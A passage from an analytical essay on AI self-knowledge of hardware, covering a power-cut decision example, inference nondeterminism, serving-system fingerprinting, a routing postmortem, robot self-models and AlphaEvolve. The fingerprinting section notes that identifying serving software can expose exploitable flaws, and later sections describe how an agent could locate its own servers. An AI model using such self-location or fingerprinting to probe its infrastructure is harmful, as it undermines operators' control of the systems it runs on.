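An assistant that is unaware of its dependence expects to finish the job either way, so it approves the cut to avoid the penalty for postponing, and averages 50. An assistant that knows it depends on one of the two sites, but not which one, expects 50 from approving and 99 from postponing, so it postpones. If it also knows its location, it postpones only when it is at A, and averages 99.5. Knowing about the dependence raises the average by 49, and knowing the location adds only 0.5.

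These values change if postponing is expensive:

| What the assistant knows | Average if postponing costs 1 | Average if postponing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dependence nor location | 50 | 50 |
| Location only | 50 | 50 |
| Dependence only | 99 | 50 |
| Both | 99.5 | 70 |

When caution reduces the payoff only slightly, the assistant can protect the job without knowing where its machine is. When caution reduces the payoff by 60, knowing only that it depends on a machine doesn't help, because the assistant still does better by approving the power cut and accepting the risk to the job. Knowing the location as well raises its expected payoff by 20. Knowing the location alone adds nothing in either column, because an assistant that doesn't connect its choices to a machine can't use that machine's location. The assistant must also know that a power cut would stop the machine. If it wrongly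 believed that backup generators would take over, it would approve the cut even if it knew both its dependence and its location.

Now suppose the company has 10,000 sites, the assistant is equally likely to be at any of them, and the job is worth 1,000,000. The probability that the cut hits the assistant's own site is 1 in 10,000, so knowing whether it will can improve prediction by at most 0.0015 bits. But approving the cut loses 100 on average, while postponing it still loses only 1. If the job were worth ten times as much, the average loss would be ten times as large, but the limit on the predictive gain would not change. A rare fault can therefore matter a great deal to a decision and hardly at all to prediction. (Richens and colleagues' procedure has a similar weakness, since it can estimate a small crash rate as zero.) Conversely, if the assistant wrote "color" at A and "colour" at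 B, knowing the site could improve prediction by a full bit, but probably no decision would depend on it.

An assistant could make the right choice without knowing anything about itself, though. If its instructions said to postpone power cuts while a job was running, it would average 99 in the original example. It could also treat the job as another program's work, look up the job's site on a dashboard, and protect it like any other job. The assistant needs self-knowledge when it has no such rule and the job is not listed anywhere, for example because the job is the assistant's own reasoning. The assistant does not have to care about its own survival in any of these cases, since it postpones the cut to protect the job.

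Training on prediction therefore puts only weak pressure on a system to learn about rare faults. Training on decisions could put strong pressure on it, but only if some of the decisions have results that depend on the faults.

### The same question asked 1,000 times

Measurements on real services suggest how large the predictive gain is in practice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so that it always picked the most probable one. They still got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

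Thinking Machines found that the replies differ because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. The programs that multiply tables of numbers split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When the researchers replaced these programs with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. A common explanation is that a GPU runs many calculations at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, but the calculations involved in writing a reply normally give the same result whenever the server processes exactly the same batch.

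In this experiment, X is the series of batch sizes. It fully determines the reply, so the mutual information reaches its maximum, the entropy of the replies, but this is still small. The split between "Queens" and "New York City" accounts for about 0.07 bits. The 80 complete replies account for at most log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, which is about 0.006 bits per token over 1,000 tokens. To use this information, a predictor would have to know the batch sizes and reproduce the rounding that each one causes. Knowing only that the server was busy would probably not help much.

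The new programs reduced the mutual information to zero without teaching the model anything, but they were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding can have larger effects when a model reasons at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared on these problems. The 9-point figure probably overstates the effect because the problem set is small. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation with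 16-bit numbers was 1 point.

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". In another run, rounding put "know" ahead. Each run then continues from the word the model wrote, and the reasoning diverges. But that word is part of the history h, which any predictor can read. The hardware therefore matters directly only at the few points where two words are almost tied, even if the final answers are very different.

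Such points seem to be uncommon. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had a second machine recompute a model's output using the same random choices, and more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Other differences between services are easier to detect. For example, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4-bit numbers. Karvonen and colleagues also cite tests of companies that host the model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version's. A predictor would therefore learn more about Kimi's behavior from the identity of the host than from the batch size.

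### Identifying the machine from its text

The fingerprinting method of Zhang and colleagues, described in the first section, needs the numerical scores that a model gives to candidate words, but Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, needed only the text. They tested 30 combinations of GPU and serving software with prompts sensitive to rounding, including questions on which the model was nearly undecided. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model had a 38% probability of answering "yes" on one system and 56% on another.

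At temperature zero, the researchers could identify the GPU and the software perfectly from the answers to as few as 113 prompts. If the 30 systems are equally likely, those answers contain log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, of information about the system, the maximum under the entropy bound. Knowing the system would therefore save a predictor 4.9 bits over the whole set of answers, or about 0.04 bits per answer. Answers to ordinary prompts would probably contain less information about the system, because the researchers chose these prompts for their sensitivity.

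Random sampling makes the hardware much harder to identify from a model's answers. At a temperature of 0.9, classifiers correctly identified which of three GPU types was used 58% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing, even with 50 answers to each prompt. The method also requires answers from a working copy of every candidate system, which outsiders can't obtain for closed models.

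An assistant with such a set of reference answers could in principle test itself the same way. Besides the type of GPU, it might learn something about how vulnerable it is to attack, because some popular serving programs have published security flaws. Wimbauer and colleagues warn that an attacker who identifies the program can exploit its flaws.

### Finding the cause of bad replies

In the postmortem that reported stray Thai characters, Anthropic also described a routing error. From August 5, 2025, a load balancer sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and these servers gave worse replies. The share grew after a routine change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour. Knowing which kind of server had received a request could therefore give a predictor at most 0.07 bits of information at first and 0.63 bits in the worst hour.

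The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so earlier replies were evidence about which server was in use. Suppose a wrongly chosen server gives a poor reply 20% of the time and a correct one 2% of the time. In the worst hour, a single poor reply raises the probability that the server is wrong from 16% to about 66%. If the conversation stays on that server, the probability that the next reply is poor rises from 5% to 14%.

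But a predictor could make this inference without any information about servers. It could learn from transcripts that poor replies come in runs, and represent the cause only as "something is wrong in this conversation". That representation would be part of a behavioral self-model, and it would give the same predictions.

To end the runs, engineers had to discover that routing was the cause. They deployed the fix on September 4, about a month after the error began. Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users could tell that some replies were bad, but no one could work out from that which part of the system to change.

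Another of the bugs shows how a decision can require facts that would not have helped with prediction until then. In December 2024, engineers found that Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens, and this bug began to affect replies.

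While the workaround hid the second bug, a predictor could have matched Claude's behavior without knowing about the bug. Someone deciding whether to remove the workaround needed to know about the bug, because Claude's policy was different in the hardware and software state that the removal created. Data from before the removal might not have revealed this difference, however much was collected.

### Robots that model their bodies

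Robots have a stronger practical reason than chatbots to know about their machinery, because they can't plan a movement well without some knowledge of what their motors will do. In 2006, engineers built a four-legged robot that had to discover how its parts were arranged. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the result. It then chose the next movement by finding the one for which the models' predictions differed most. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the lower part of one leg broke off, it repeated the process, inferred that the leg had become shorter, and found a different gait.

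The robot's candidate self-models were arrangements of eight limbs, and after the damage they differed only in limb size. None of them included a processor. If the robot's computer had started making errors, the robot could only have tried to explain the resulting movements by changing the leg lengths in its self-models.

Newer robots learn richer models of the same kind, which describe their limbs and joints. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023), robots learned their shape and how their motors moved them by watching video of themselves, and they used what they learned to detect damage and recover from it. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026), a robot arm learned the axes of its joints and could then predict where its tip would be. Its median error was 6.4 mm, while the standard model was off by 11.7 mm even after calibration.

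The self-model in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) implicitly learns the delays in the robot's sensing, along with properties such as mass and friction. A delay could come from the camera, a cable or the processor, but the robot needs only the total to predict its movements. It doesn't need to identify the slow part unless it can do something about it.

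*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) gives a vehicle's motion model a written description of damage. The model predicts the next state of the vehicle as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_{t-H+1:t},\,u_{t-H+1:t},\,d_t)$$

where s is the vehicle's state, u the commands, d the damage and H the number of past steps it considers. The function depends on the damage much as $\pi_x$ depends on x. But d changes what the vehicle does in response to the commands, and the formula takes the commands themselves as given. A description such as "the processor is overheating" would fit only if the overheating affected how the vehicle carried out its commands. The dependence of the choices on the processor would still be missing, as it is when hardened AIXI learns from tampering.

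A robot may not need a model of its body to cope with damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes one group of methods that builds such a model and another that searches directly for commands that work. Direct search often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like its pre-damage simulation, while self-modeling can handle very large changes, so the case for a self-model is strongest when the damage is severe.

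### Finding one's own body among identical ones

A robot also has to know which body its model describes. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an external camera to record a humanoid robot with 29 joints in a scene with a person or another robot. Nobody told the robot what it looked like or which figure it was. It learned to match its joint readings with the figures visible at the same moment, since the readings fit one of those figures but usually none from another time.

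In a simulation with two identical robots, an AI system picked out its own body in 99.5% of frames. It could not tell the robots apart by appearance, so it had to rely on its joint readings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 62% of the time when given the same scene and the joint angles.

The robot then learned a three-dimensional model of the body it had identified, and used the model to touch a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the labels of the two figures in half the training examples, the overlap between the predicted and actual body fell from 0.90 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that is wrong about which body is its own can also learn a wrong model of its body, just as a language model that mistakes itself for Claude can form false beliefs about its chips.

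An assistant at site A or B could locate itself by a similar method if it could read live logs from both sites. It could write an unusual sentence and check which log recorded that sentence being generated. This would work even if the sites ran identical weights on identical chips, because they would be handling different conversations. The logs would correspond to the robot's camera, and the assistant's own text to the robot's joint readings.

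The humanoid robot learned where its body was but not where its computer was. Everything it had learned about its body would still be true if its joint readings were sent by radio to a computer in another room. Destroying that computer would stop the robot from choosing actions, whereas breaking an arm would change which actions it could carry out.

### Systems that improve their own infrastructure

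Some AI systems now work on improving the chips and programs that run models like them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. The system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important program in Gemini 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The models that benefited include those that AlphaEvolve uses.

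A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It proposed an unusual circuit that Google built into the chips, which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, it also found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Other work aims to automate the software that serves models, including *Autopoiesis* (2026), which proposes a "self-evolving" system.

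A system can do this without knowing a lot about its hardware. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a human programmer supplies instructions for the task, some initial code and an evaluator that scores the results. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), nobody gave AlphaEvolve any details of the hardware when it sped up the matrix multiplication. It found the improvement from measured running times. A search of this kind can find a program that suits a chip even if the language model can't explain why it does, because the tests filter out proposals that don't work.

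Gemini probably has a lot of general knowledge about TPUs, which would help it propose good programs. It could connect this knowledge to itself by the two-step inference described in the previous section, but doing so wouldn't improve its score, because a faster program gets the same score whether it will run Gemini or another company's model.

AlphaEvolve's improvements also come too late to change the process that proposes them. A faster training program helps produce a later model, and a new circuit appears in future chips. The published results are therefore good evidence of engineering ability, and perhaps of engineering knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence of self-location or of knowledge about what could stop the system.

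The situation would be different for an agent whose work could interrupt its own process. Suppose an agent maintains the serving software at sites A and B, and its process stays at A for the whole task. It installs an update, restarts the servers at A and plans to check that everything works. If it doesn't know that it runs on those servers, it won't prepare for the restart, which will stop its process before it can do the check. An agent that knows this can first leave instructions for whatever process takes over, or update A last. This is the power-cut problem in an ordinary job, and knowing the facts about the hardware improves the agent's score.

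The agent could learn some of these facts from experience if it keeps a record that survives the restart. Suppose the record shows that its work broke off after all ten restarts at A and after none of the ten at B. If each restart had an independent one-half chance of interrupting the work, the probability of this pattern would be about one in a million. The agent would have strong evidence that its work depends on the servers at A and that restarting them interrupts it. But if a load balancer moved the agent between sites from one task to the next, this pattern would disappear, and the agent would need to look up its current site each time.

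Access to a computer can also mislead an agent about its hardware. Coding agents often run commands in a sandbox, a separate computer or virtual machine where they can work without damaging anything important. If an agent requests a list of processors from the operating system there, it gets the sandbox's processors. The chips that run the language model may be in a different building, so an agent could know every detail of the sandbox's hardware without knowing anything about its own. The sandbox is more like a robot's arm than the computer that controls it. Deleting the sandbox would destroy the agent's files and end its ability to run commands, but the model could still write a reply to report the problem.
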